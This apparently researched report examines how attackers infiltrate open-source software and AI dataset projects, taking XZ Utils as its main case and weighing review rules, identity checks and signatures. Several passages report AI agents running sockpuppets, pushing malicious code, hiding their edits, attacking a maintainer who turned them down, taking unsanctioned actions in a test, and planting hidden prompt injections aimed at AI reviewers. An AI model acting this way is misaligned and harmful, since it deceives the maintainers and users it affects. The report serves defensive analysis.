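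A state intelligence service has the strongest reason to be patient. It can pay people for years, run several attempts at once and accept that most will fail. However, it can also recruit an employee of an AI company, which few criminals can do and which gives more direct access to the model than any public dataset. Infiltrating an open project would suit a state that couldn't get inside the company, or one that wanted to affect many companies through a dataset they all use.

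### Do AI agents make patience cheaper?

The estimates above assume that a person does the years of useful work. On 1 February 2026 an AI agent appeared on GitHub under the name Kai Gritun, and within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories. *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that projects including the build tool Nx accepted some of them. The agent discussed technical points with the maintainers and revised its work when they asked, and they did not know it was an AI.

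Kai Gritun then emailed maintainers to offer paid help, citing the accepted changes as proof of its skill. It told Nolan Lawson, an engineer at the security company Socket, in an email that it was an AI agent. The published accounts describe no malicious code, and whoever ran the agent seems to have wanted customers.

Apostol compares the case to XZ Utils and writes that a human developer would have needed months to build such a reputation. That is true of the list of accepted changes, but Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils by staying with the project until its owner relied on the help. Kai Gritun averaged about one proposal per project, and no project is reported to have offered it commit access.

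AI agents reduce the work of an infiltration more than the wait. An agent could now do most of the routine maintenance that Jia Tan did in 2023, for the price of the computing. But maintainers can still take as long as they like to decide whom to trust, so the 14 months Jia Tan spent earning trust might not shrink much.

An agent can wait in many places at once, though. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of ending in a maintainer's role. One attempt is hardly worth making. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

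1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. But the accounts might share a writing style, an email provider or a pattern of working hours, so if one project exposed an account, other projects could use those similarities to find the rest. The attacker would also have to settle for whichever project accepted them, and important developers might not use it.

### Agents that push back

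Sockpuppets like Kumar and Ens also take work to run, but in the July 2026 test the agent did that work itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it researched the project's maintainers, created several identities and used them to press for approval of its code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

The person who challenged it was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who had no role in the project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a second account, also run by the agent, then claimed to be a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. The student did not realise that both accounts were AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed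 that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal.

AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. The agent mistakenly thought compromising the project would help it solve the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Across all the models tested, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no harm from these actions and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but it warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

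The agent persisted for a day and a half, far less time than the XZ Utils attacker. It had no record of good work when it submitted the malicious code, and its false witness appeared only after the challenge. But a human attacker could give agents a slower plan.

An earlier case happened outside any test. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a small proposal from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later apologised. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account.

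The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack. A later post in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the operator's usual guidance, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, but he gives the evidence for each.

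The pressure failed, and Matplotlib's developers later decided that the proposed change wasn't worth having anyway. Such pressure can still do harm, though. Shambaugh had colleagues and a written policy to point to, while Collin was practically alone.

Pressure worked better at Fedora, where a developer found in May 2026 that an agent using a contributor's account had been reassigning bug reports and posting unhelpful replies. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the agent had also persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, and Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that developers reverted the patches. The account's owner said someone had stolen his credentials, which others could not confirm, and an early review found nothing plainly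 malicious. The maintainers seem to have given in, as Collin once did with Jia Tan, because the other party kept arguing.

At least one AI agent has had a dispute with the editors of Wikipedia, a major source of training data. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent named Tom that wrote articles on subjects including AI safety methods. After the editors banned it, it wrote several blog posts complaining about them.

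### A flood of contributions

Most machine-written contributions come from people who want to help, earn a reward or build a CV, but checking them still takes up maintainers' time. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight hours to check. At two hours each, 200 reports would take one person ten 40-hour weeks.

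Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He wrote that the rest took "a serious mental toll". He closed the programme that paid for reports, then began accepting them again a month later without payment.

Other projects have also become stricter. Nesbitt records in *OSS Is Going Just Great* that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a single AI-generated proposal of 13,000 lines in November 2025. Geerling (2026), who manages more than 300 projects, notes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub now lets owners switch off pull requests entirely. Projects that do so avoid the flood of AI-generated submissions, but they also lose honest newcomers who might have become maintainers.

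This could make infiltration easier or harder. Tired maintainers are easier to pressure, and a thoughtful contributor who answers questions and sticks around will look especially valuable among hundreds of careless ones. But a stranger's quick fixes are no longer strong evidence that the stranger can be trusted.

The maintainers of OpenClaw have already seen people exploit such signals. Their project gave contributors badges based on how many of their changes it had accepted. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), maintainer Vincent Koc says people copied other contributors' proposals to earn the badges and look credible. The team now gives more weight to screenshots, test results, explanations and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with an AI agent. These show whether someone has thought about a change, but a capable agent could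 produce all of them for a dishonest contributor.

If small fixes stop earning trust, an infiltrator will have to offer something more demanding, such as years of responsibility for a difficult part of the project or a meeting in person. AI agents would then have reduced the work in the early stage of an infiltration without making the infiltration as a whole any easier.

### AI on the defenders' side

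AI can also relieve the exhaustion that made XZ Utils vulnerable. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is one maintainer's account of using an AI agent on 20 neglected repositories from CPAN, the main archive of software for the Perl programming language. The maintainer reviewed and merged 575 changes, published 58 releases, and fixed security holes and bugs that had gone unfixed for years. If Collin had had such help in 2022, he might have had less need of Jia Tan. But the maintainer merged about 27 changes a day, which leaves little time to check each one for signs of an attack.

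Datadog, the monitoring company, uses language models to look for malicious changes among the nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests it receives each week. In February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent, attacked two of Datadog's public repositories. Hamsen and colleagues report that the first malicious pull request triggered a command in an automated workflow 17 seconds after it arrived, but the command failed. The alert came 16 seconds later. A second pull request, 18 minutes after the first, ran its command successfully, and the attacker used the access to add a harmless change to a new branch, a separate line of work within the repository.

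The AI reviewer recognised the attack very quickly, but too late to stop the code from running. The damage stayed small because Datadog had limited the workflow, which could not alter the main branch or approve its own proposals and held no critical secrets. The agent also hid instructions in two bug reports to try to mislead the Claude-based system that sorts them, but Claude identified the attempts and ignored them. The whole attack took a few hours and did not rely on earned trust, which supports the sceptics.

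A patient infiltrator would write a more persuasive proposal. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that undid earlier security fixes, restoring old weaknesses. Each change had a title and description that used one of 15 kinds of persuasion, such as presenting the change as routine code cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected most of the malicious changes. Weaker models rejected about half under the least effective kinds of persuasion and fewer than 40% under a more effective one. A volunteer project that can afford only a weak reviewer may get little protection from it, and its approval could even make a tired maintainer less careful.

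Attackers have begun to address the AI reviewers directly, though rarely. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for text that people cannot see on the page but an AI system will read. It found 43 attacks in bug reports, proposals and comments, about one per 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 targeted a specific agent that the project ran, and eight of the 43 tried to forge an agent's verdict. An infiltrator who had become a maintainer would not need hidden text, since a maintainer can often change the AI reviewer's instructions or overrule its verdict.

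These reviewers look for code that does something it shouldn't. One of them could also read every row of a large dataset instead of a sample that may be too small, but neither Datadog's experience nor the tests on software changes shows whether it would recognise a poisoned row.

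## Which rules about people and power make a takeover harder?

An AI reviewer can examine a change, but people still decide who may accept changes and who may publish them. At XZ Utils, Lasse Collin made those decisions alone, while exhausted and under pressure. Larger projects have written rules for these decisions, many of which are older than the XZ attack. Nobody is known to have run a controlled test of these rules against a patient impostor, so any judgment about whether one would have stopped Jia Tan comes from reasoning about a single case.

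### Approval by a second person

An administrator of a GitHub project can require a second person to approve each proposed change before it enters the main version of the code, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. This rule keeps a newly promoted infiltrator from accepting their own work, which Jia Tan did 24 times. Administrators can bypass the rule by default, so a project also has to remove that exception.

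At a meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 organisations, one participant proposed that several people check every change (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes a library of approved software components and argues that review by several parties would remove the dependence on one maintainer that the XZ attacker exploited.

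That is true of the dependence, but compulsory approval by a second reviewer probably would not have stopped the backdoor. It would have made Jia Tan explain more changes to Collin, who would have been the second reviewer in early 2024, but Collin could not read a damaged test file any better than anyone else. "Build scripts is where everyone has blind spots," one participant told Lin and colleagues, and the altered build script would not have come up for review at all, because Jia Tan put it only in the release archive.

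The rule also applies to accounts rather than people, so an infiltrator who got two identities promoted could use one to approve the other's work, much as the LiteLLM attacker did with two stolen tokens. The rule is hardest for small projects to follow, and a project with one active maintainer can't follow it at all. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, a set of interviews with five open-source specialists, Aeva Black of the US cybersecurity agency CISA says that practices such as public review work less well where there are only one or a few maintainers.

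### Separating merging from publishing

Another approach is to let many people change a project but few people release it. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, works this way. The foundation's *Decision Making* says that a change to the code stands if nobody objects, but a release needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against. Votes should stay open for at least 72 hours. The foundation also requires each committee to have at least three active members, since a smaller one could not approve a release. Someone who gains commit access can therefore change the code but can't release it alone.

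Smaller projects can get part of this protection from PyPI. PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023) describes how an automated GitHub process can publish a package without a stored password, and how a project can require approval from a chosen group of maintainers for each run. Without that approval step, the arrangement protects much less. PyPI's *Security model* warns maintainers to treat the ability to start the process like a publishing token. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval step in the week of the October attack.

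A simple calculation gives an idea of what these rules can achieve. Suppose a project has 20 people who can publish, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of turning out to be dishonest or losing control of their account. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

| Who can publish | Chance in a year that a bad release is possible |
|---|---|
| Any one of 20 people | 33% |
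| Any two of 20 people together | 6.0% |
| Any one of three people | 5.9% |
| Any two of three people together | 0.1% |

The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes the accounts are independent, which sockpuppets are not. Still, cutting publishers from 20 to three helps about as much as requiring two of the 20 to sign, and it doesn't slow releases.

Of the rules about people, this one had the best chance of stopping the XZ backdoor. If Collin had built the archive for version 5.6.0 from the public code, the altered script would have been missing and the test files would have done nothing. A vote alone would have been weaker. Three people could have approved Jia Tan's archive after checking that it compiled and worked, and it did both on most computers. The attacker might have adapted to the rule by putting the script in the public code, where more people could have seen it. The rule delays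 releases, which matters most when a release fixes a security hole.

### Promotion by criteria and vote

The Apache Software Foundation's *Adding committers* describes how a typical Apache project grants commit access. Members of the management committee discuss a candidate privately, then hold a week-long vote. The candidate needs at least three votes in favour and no vetoes. Debian asks for more in *Applying to Become a Member*, which tells newcomers to send in fixes, have an existing developer check and upload their packages for a while, and find a developer who will vouch for them. They also need a member to certify their cryptographic key, usually in person, and an "application manager" then takes them through the remaining steps. Debian says it checks applicants' identity and intentions because of the risk of compromise.

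Neither procedure leaves the decision to a single tired person. Outsiders cannot vote, so accounts like Kumar and Ens could have complained, but their complaints would not have counted as votes.

Jia Tan might well have passed anyway. Apache suggests looking at how candidates respond to criticism, whether they answer other people's questions, and how they help with "not-so-fun tasks". Jia Tan's record in 2023 would have scored well on the last two. Another suggested test is whether a candidate's patches are easy to apply "with only a cursory review". This is a reasonable measure of skill, but it rewards contributors for making reviewers less attentive. One participant in the meeting that Lin and colleagues summarise proposed judging all of a person's changes over time instead of one by one. That would have misled anyone assessing Jia Tan before 2024, since all eight malicious commits that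 *Wolves in the Repository* lists date from that year.

A long procedure may not deter a patient attacker either. Klode (2008), in *I am a Debian Developer now!*, reports being admitted 14 months after applying, as long as Jia Tan took to get from a first patch to commit access. But Klode thanks at least six people for their part in the process, including a sponsor, an advocate and two people who signed the key. An infiltrator would have had to satisfy all of them, whereas Jia Tan had to satisfy only Collin.

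Apache warns in its guidance that setting the bar too high for new people "has been the eventual death of many projects", and that inviting someone too early carries very little risk because a project can undo mistakes. This is good advice for most software but less so for a training dataset, because restoring the old file does not fix models already trained on the bad one. XZ Utils could not have used a voting rule without joining a larger organisation, because it had nobody else to vote.

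### Handovers, retirement and unused permissions

Dominic Tarr gave event-stream to a stranger because he no longer used it. A rule for retiring projects would have given him another choice. When an Apache project can no longer find three active committee members, the foundation can move it to the Attic, a read-only archive. Anyone may copy the code and continue the work under a new name, but they don't automatically inherit the old project's users, so a rule like this would have blocked the event-stream takeover at the first step.

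Retirement suits many datasets even better than software, since researchers often want a dataset to stay the same. But somebody must still be able to withdraw a dataset, as LAION had to do with its largest image list. Retirement would not have helped XZ Utils, because it was still maintained, though slowly.

Permissions can also expire while a project continues. English Wikipedia removes an administrator's rights after a year without any edits or administrative actions. The rule protects against someone stealing or buying a forgotten account. It takes little work, though the project has to check that anyone who asks for the rights back is the original account holder. It doesn't stop an infiltrator who stays active, and at XZ Utils in 2023 such a rule would have been more likely to remove Collin, the original maintainer, than Jia Tan, the infiltrator.

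### Pay, workload and somewhere to turn

The XZ attacker began by offering help, which was attractive because Collin needed it. A company or public fund can pay a maintainer, or a project can share the work among several people, so that the next stranger's offer is less tempting. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, another of the specialists in the DFRLab interviews, calls the habit of heaping demands on maintainers "a material security issue". Scott points out that overworked maintainers have less time to vet new colleagues and stronger reasons to want them.

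Alpha-Omega, a project that Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund, pays for security work on important open-source software, and the German government finances the Sovereign Tech Fund. In their April 2024 alert, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam credit Alpha-Omega with a "proven impact" on two JavaScript projects, Node.js and jQuery, but give no figures. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) records similar praise for Alpha-Omega's work on Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing. The praise came from a July 2025 meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. Nobody has shown that funded projects suffer fewer infiltrations, and this would be very hard to show with only two confirmed cases.

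Earlier support for XZ Utils might have kept the attack from starting, and capable people did come forward after the backdoor became public. But money would not have cured Collin's health problems, and the obvious candidate for a paid post in the summer of 2022 was Jia Tan.

Maintainers also need someone outside the project to consult when they feel under pressure. The OpenJS Foundation could compare the emails it received in 2024 with approaches to other projects, whereas a lone maintainer would have seen only one set of messages. An outsider can also help against sockpuppets by asking whether the angry users have any history. Such help might have made it easier for Collin to deal with Kumar and Ens in 2022. The main risk is treating rude but genuine users as attackers. CISA has published materials for a practice exercise based on a similar attack, which a project can use before it is targeted.

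### The April 2024 warning signs

Bender Ginn led the OpenJS Foundation and Arasaratnam led the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) when they published the alert. They list eight patterns that should make a maintainer suspicious. Most appeared in the XZ attack, but at very different times.

| Warning sign | In the XZ attack |
|---|---|
| Little-known people pursue a maintainer persistently | Kumar and Ens, April to June 2022 |
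| A newcomer asks to become a maintainer | No public request by Jia Tan, but Ens urged a handover in June 2022 |
| Other unknown people support the newcomer | Kumar pressed for Jia Tan's patch in 2022, and new accounts backed the update at Debian in March 2024 |
| Proposals contain files that people cannot read | Test files, February 2024 |
| Code is deliberately hard to understand | The hidden script, February 2024 |
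| Security problems start small and grow | A change to a less safe printing function in another project, libarchive, in 2021 |
| The project is built or released in an unusual way | The altered release archive, February 2024 |
| Someone creates false urgency | Complaints in 2022 and the push at Debian in March 2024 |

Collin gave Jia Tan commit access by the end of 2022. By then he could have seen the complaints and perhaps the libarchive change, but impatient users complain on ordinary projects too. The unreadable files and the odd archive are much better evidence of an attack, but they appeared after Jia Tan had a maintainer's authority. The social signs are therefore more useful as a reason to slow down than as proof that someone is lying.

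Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam also advise maintainers to notice how an exchange makes them feel, because messages that cause self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack. They recommend two-factor authentication, a second reviewer even for a maintainer's own changes, readable code with few binary files, and limits on who can publish to npm. They also suggest periodically reviewing the list of maintainers and asking whether anybody has met each person at an event or a working-group meeting. They admit that these measures "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack", and regard proper support for maintainers as the main deterrent.

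### Wikipedia's rules, and how they failed

Of the large sources of training data, Wikipedia has the most developed rules about people, and its editors gain rights in steps. On the English edition, an account usually has to be four days old and have made ten edits before it can change lightly protected articles. Articles on the most disputed subjects often require 30 days and 500 edits. Administrators, who can delete pages and block other users, are chosen through a public discussion or an election. Since 2018 they have needed a separate permission to change the code that runs in every reader's browser.

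Almost everything done on Wikipedia leaves a public record, including edits, blocks and changes to a user's rights. Anyone who suspects that one person is running several accounts can ask for an investigation. A small group of trusted users can then look at technical data such as the accounts' internet addresses. Because this power invites abuse, Wikimedia requires each Wikipedia edition to have either at least two such users or none, so that they can check each other.

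These rules have caught someone very close to promotion. In October 2021, English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected body that handles serious disputes, blocked a popular candidate for administrator during the vote because it had concluded that the account belonged to an editor the community had already banned. The candidate had won wide support through useful work, as Jia Tan did. The deception was detected by the committee, which had access to evidence other than what the voters saw.

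On Croatian Wikipedia, the people who applied the rules were the problem. A 2021 assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that a group of administrators and editors had effectively controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020 and deliberately distorted articles, especially on twentieth-century history. They used their powers to block people who objected. Croatian newspapers reported on the problem in 2013, and public logs recorded the blocks, but people outside the group took several more years to break its control.

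This is perhaps the nearest known case to a hostile takeover of a source of AI training data. It was not an infiltration like XZ, and nobody has suggested that the administrators cared about AI. But anyone who trained a model on snapshots from those years would have trained it on the distorted articles. Votes and graded rights did little to prevent this because the same group dominated a small community. A public log helps only if someone outside the group reads it and has the power to act.

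### What open AI projects do

Most open language-model projects are harder to join than XZ Utils was. A 2025 study of 14 such projects by Linåker and colleagues distinguishes five arrangements: control by one company, control by one research institute, a partnership of several institutes, volunteer projects sponsored by a non-profit, and volunteer projects sponsored by a company. In nearly all of them, a small core group, often of paid staff, makes the final decisions.

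These rules vary widely between projects. Meta decides what goes into its Llama models and lets outsiders adapt them afterwards. AI Singapore's agreements with most outside partners specify what each may contribute. Ten German organisations divided the work on OpenGPT-X under a grant agreement. BigScience divided its volunteers into working groups, but Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's operators. EleutherAI's core team keeps control of its evaluation harness because thousands of people depend on it and a careless change could break their work.

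These arrangements were adopted mostly because of funding, scarce computing power and consistent design, not fear of infiltrators, but they still make infiltration harder. Someone who spends two years being helpful on a chat server won't usually end up deciding what a model trains on. The arrangements also have drawbacks. An EleutherAI interviewee said BigScience's committees took "a lot of work, a lot of time" and ended in compromise more than agreement.

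Staff shortages are the weak point, as they were at XZ Utils. One interviewee described telling people who proposed a good project that nobody was free to run it, then asking if they would like to be in charge. This is a sensible way to run a volunteer community, but an infiltrator would welcome the offer. Masakhane, a research community for African languages, hired a full-time community manager because the volunteers doing the job kept moving on.

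Control over a project's direction is also different from permission to change its files. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes four roles for members of an organisation's account.

| Role | What the member can change |
|---|---|
| Read | Nothing |
| Contributor | Only the repositories that the member created |
| Write | Every repository in the organisation, including renaming or deleting it |
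| Admin | Every repository, and who the members are |

A volunteer who needs to edit one dataset that someone else created must either propose changes or receive the write role, which covers everything the organisation owns. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes a way to limit members to a group of repositories, but it is available only on paid plans. The volunteer projects that accept the most strangers are probably the least likely to pay for it.

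Merging a change into the main version of a repository on the hub also normally publishes it, because anyone who downloads the repository without pinning a revision immediately gets the change. An account with the write role can therefore publish alone, as can the owner of a personal account. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains how to propose and discuss changes but mentions no setting that requires a second person's approval, though such a setting may exist elsewhere.

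Teams can agree to review each other's work even where review isn't enforced. The *Hugging Face Workflow Guide* that ABC Center, a research centre, wrote for its members asks even those with write access to open a pull request and tag one or two colleagues. This catches honest mistakes, and an unannounced direct change would stand out in a team that normally uses pull requests. But where review is only a custom, a dishonest member can skip it.

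The hub also lets people with write access permanently hide comments on a repository. This helps against abuse, but a hostile maintainer could use it to hide a user's report of strange rows. Users therefore need a place outside the project to report suspicious datasets, just as maintainers need one to report pressure.

Hugging Face has recently added protections against stolen credentials. According to its *Changelog* (2026), projects have been able to publish from automated systems without a stored token since June, and large customers can create accounts for automated work that don't belong to any one employee. A later version of the *Changelog* lists sign-in by fingerprint, face or security key. These features make it harder to steal a maintainer's authority, but an infiltrator has been given that authority legitimately.

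### Should maintainers have to prove who they are?

Every rule so far would be stronger if a project knew that each account belonged to a different, real person. At the July 2025 meeting, some US government participants said that certain organisations already check the identity of every maintainer whose software they use. They were worried about foreign influence and fake accounts, and mentioned banning software if the authorities found something wrong. Others disagreed, saying that reputation and a visible process can take the place of a name. In their view, a buyer of commercial software knows the company but can't see how it works, while a user of open-source software can see how people made it without knowing who they are.

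Hamer and colleagues also report that one participant objected to that second view because "no one is really looking" at the code. If so, a project has to examine either the person or the change. This is the main point in dispute, and it applies even more to datasets, where hardly anyone reads the rows.

Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF told DFRLab that corporate-style background checks and monitoring are neither economically nor socially acceptable among open-source developers. Many volunteers have good reasons to use a pseudonym. Some live under governments that punish them for their views, and others want to avoid harassment or keep a hobby separate from a job. Screening by nationality would exclude many honest people to hinder a few spies, who could claim another nationality anyway.

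Linux distributions have argued for years about how to verify contributors' identities, and their rules differ. Gentoo's *GLEP 80* recommends meeting in person and checking a government-issued document. The Debian Wiki asks for signatures from two existing members but accepts pseudonyms in some circumstances. By December 2025 Debian also allowed endorsements from several members in place of those signatures. *What defines an identity?* (2014), by a Debian developer, had argued that government papers alone were not enough.

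*Devuan Keyring* (2014), a message to another distribution's mailing list, argues more bluntly that an intelligence service can easily get false identity documents but can't so easily fake a history of working with someone. That would take more time and money than hacking or recruiting an existing member. This still seems right for most attackers, since known thefts of access far outnumber known infiltrations. Jia Tan nevertheless built up such a history, and AI agents have since made doing so faster and cheaper.

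Identity checks would probably do more against a group of fake identities than against one well-prepared spy. Under such checks, Jia Tan, Kumar, Ens and Jansen would have needed four faces and four sets of identity papers to pass as four people. A request for a meeting in 2022 might have driven away a lone criminal, but a state could have sent someone with a convincing passport. Nobody knows whether Jia Tan was a lone criminal or a state operation, so it is unclear whether a check would have protected XZ Utils.

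A project could let contributors remain anonymous and vet only the two or three people who can publish, for example by having several existing members meet each of them. Those members would need to confirm that the account belongs to one person who isn't also running another, but they wouldn't need to learn a legal name. This would burden very few volunteers, though some of those with the best reasons for staying hidden might still have to turn the role down.

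## What can hashes, signatures and rebuildable data prove?

Even when a project vets its publishers, users still have to trust them. Users can also check the files themselves, using methods that range from comparing a short fingerprint to rebuilding an entire dataset. The easy, common checks mostly detect changes made to a file after its publisher has finished with it. A poisoned file that a maintainer publishes in the normal way will pass nearly all of these checks.

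### Fingerprints and fixed versions

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. A user whose copy gives the expected hash therefore has the same file that the hash was computed from. The match doesn't prove that the file is free of poison, because the poison may have been added before the hash was computed.

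The expected hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If a project posts a dataset and its hash on the same page, anyone who controls the page can replace both. Carlini and colleagues keep their own backup of the hashes for some of the image datasets they studied, so if a maintainer later altered one of those published hashes, it would no longer match the backup.

Pinning a revision on GitHub or Hugging Face gives similar protection. The revision's identifier is a hash that depends on the files and their history, so a pinned download delivers the same files or fails. A dated model name gives weaker protection. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) advises programmers to request "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" rather than "gpt-4o", which the provider can point at a newer model. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the user still relies on the provider not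 to change the model behind the dated name.

Pinning can also prolong an attack. Someone who pinned XZ Utils 5.6.0 would have kept the backdoor until they heard about it and changed the pinned version.

### Signatures and public logs

A signature ties a hash to a person or account. The publisher signs the hash with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key approved this exact file. It does not show that the person is honest, and a hostile maintainer can validly sign poisoned data. Jia Tan signed the backdoored XZ Utils releases, and users who checked the signatures would have found them valid.

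An attacker can also exploit a signature without being a maintainer or stealing a key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* describes how attackers inserted malicious code into a SolarWinds product before the company distributed it. The company's trusted, signed update channel then delivered the code to roughly 18,000 organisations.

Sigstore is a set of free tools that let publishers sign files without guarding a key for years. A publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a key that soon expires. The signature then goes into a public log called Rekor. Sigstore's *Rekor* describes the log as a tamper-resistant ledger that anyone can search. An entry proves that someone with access to a particular account signed a particular file, and nobody should be able to erase it without being noticed.

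The log is most useful against account thieves. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitoring tool that tells maintainers when somebody signs a release in their name, so the owner of a hijacked account could find out quickly. However, a thief who publishes without signing would leave no entry, and an infiltrator would only receive a notice about their own release. Trail of Bits also warns that a log entry is not trustworthy by default.

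Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of dataset contents, modelled on the one that helps browsers detect false website certificates. If users compared their copies with the log, a hostile maintainer could still poison the dataset, but could not give one developer a poisoned version and everyone else a clean one. Any poison would have to be in the copy that critics can inspect.

### Records of how a file was made

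SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a file was built. The record lists the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of its inputs. SLSA's Build track has three levels above the baseline of no guarantees. Level 1 requires only the record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to be hardened against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 added requirements for the history of the source code.

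If Linux distributions had required a build record from an independent build service, Jia Tan could not have used a personal computer to add the altered script to the XZ Utils archive.

For a filtered dataset, the build record would list the filter's revision, its settings and the crawl it processed. A maintainer could write a biased filter and the record would still be accurate. The record also helps only if users read it. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own system built and signed a malicious version from a lookalike copy of the project. An accurate build record would have named the lookalike, but a user who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the release.

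The OpenSSF model-signing standard applies hashing and signing to AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its software in April 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in a model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. A user's computer can then hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest. The standard supports models of any format or size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, certificates or ordinary keys.

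The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the text that a program wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. If the publisher signed only the weights, an attacker can alter the templates without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release prevents the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

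Signing can stop insiders who cannot use the signing key, but an infiltrator who becomes a maintainer usually can use it. In a 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the standard, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a partly trained model. If the training system had signed each saved version and the saboteurs could not use the key, the change would have shown when training resumed.

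### How many publishers sign

Few people signed anything on Hugging Face before the standard existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed changes among 2.02 million in 2023, and the site could verify only 296 of those signatures. On Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one, but about a quarter of the signatures failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as expiry. A rule can therefore get people to sign without ensuring that they look after their keys.

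Some large publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac reports that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has built signing into its upload software and that its servers check the signatures. In July 2026 his group still listed dataset signing as future work. The existing software could sign datasets with few changes, since it treats a model as a folder of files.

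### A release without a matching source

Jia Tan put the altered script in XZ Utils' release archive but left it out of the public code. AI models often have a similar gap between code and release, because developers write the training code on GitHub and publish the finished model on Hugging Face.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, measured how well Hugging Face and GitHub stay synchronized. They took 388,444 models that had a task label in June 2024 and searched each description for a GitHub link containing the name of the model or its owner. They found one for 32,149 models, or 8.27%. This understates how many models have a source. When the researchers searched by hand for the sources of 971 popular language models without a detected link, they found GitHub repositories for 698, but only 236 of those models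 had the necessary training material there.

They then compared the histories of 904 popular models with the 325 GitHub repositories behind them. Changes on GitHub were followed by a counterpart on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of the model families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and often one was inactive while work continued on the other. In November 2024, for example, someone updated the chat template of the model Yi-34B-Chat on Hugging Face while its GitHub repository stayed inactive for more than two weeks. The study compared only the timing of changes, so it can't show how many were copied from one site to the other.

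These mismatches are probably almost all innocent. Most differences between XZ Utils' code and its archives were innocent too, and they made the altered script less conspicuous. An attacker's edit to a model on the hub could likewise pass for an update that nobody had copied across. The check is also much harder for a model, because confirming that published code produced a set of weights requires training the model again, while comparing an archive with its source takes minutes.

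### Two people rebuild a dataset

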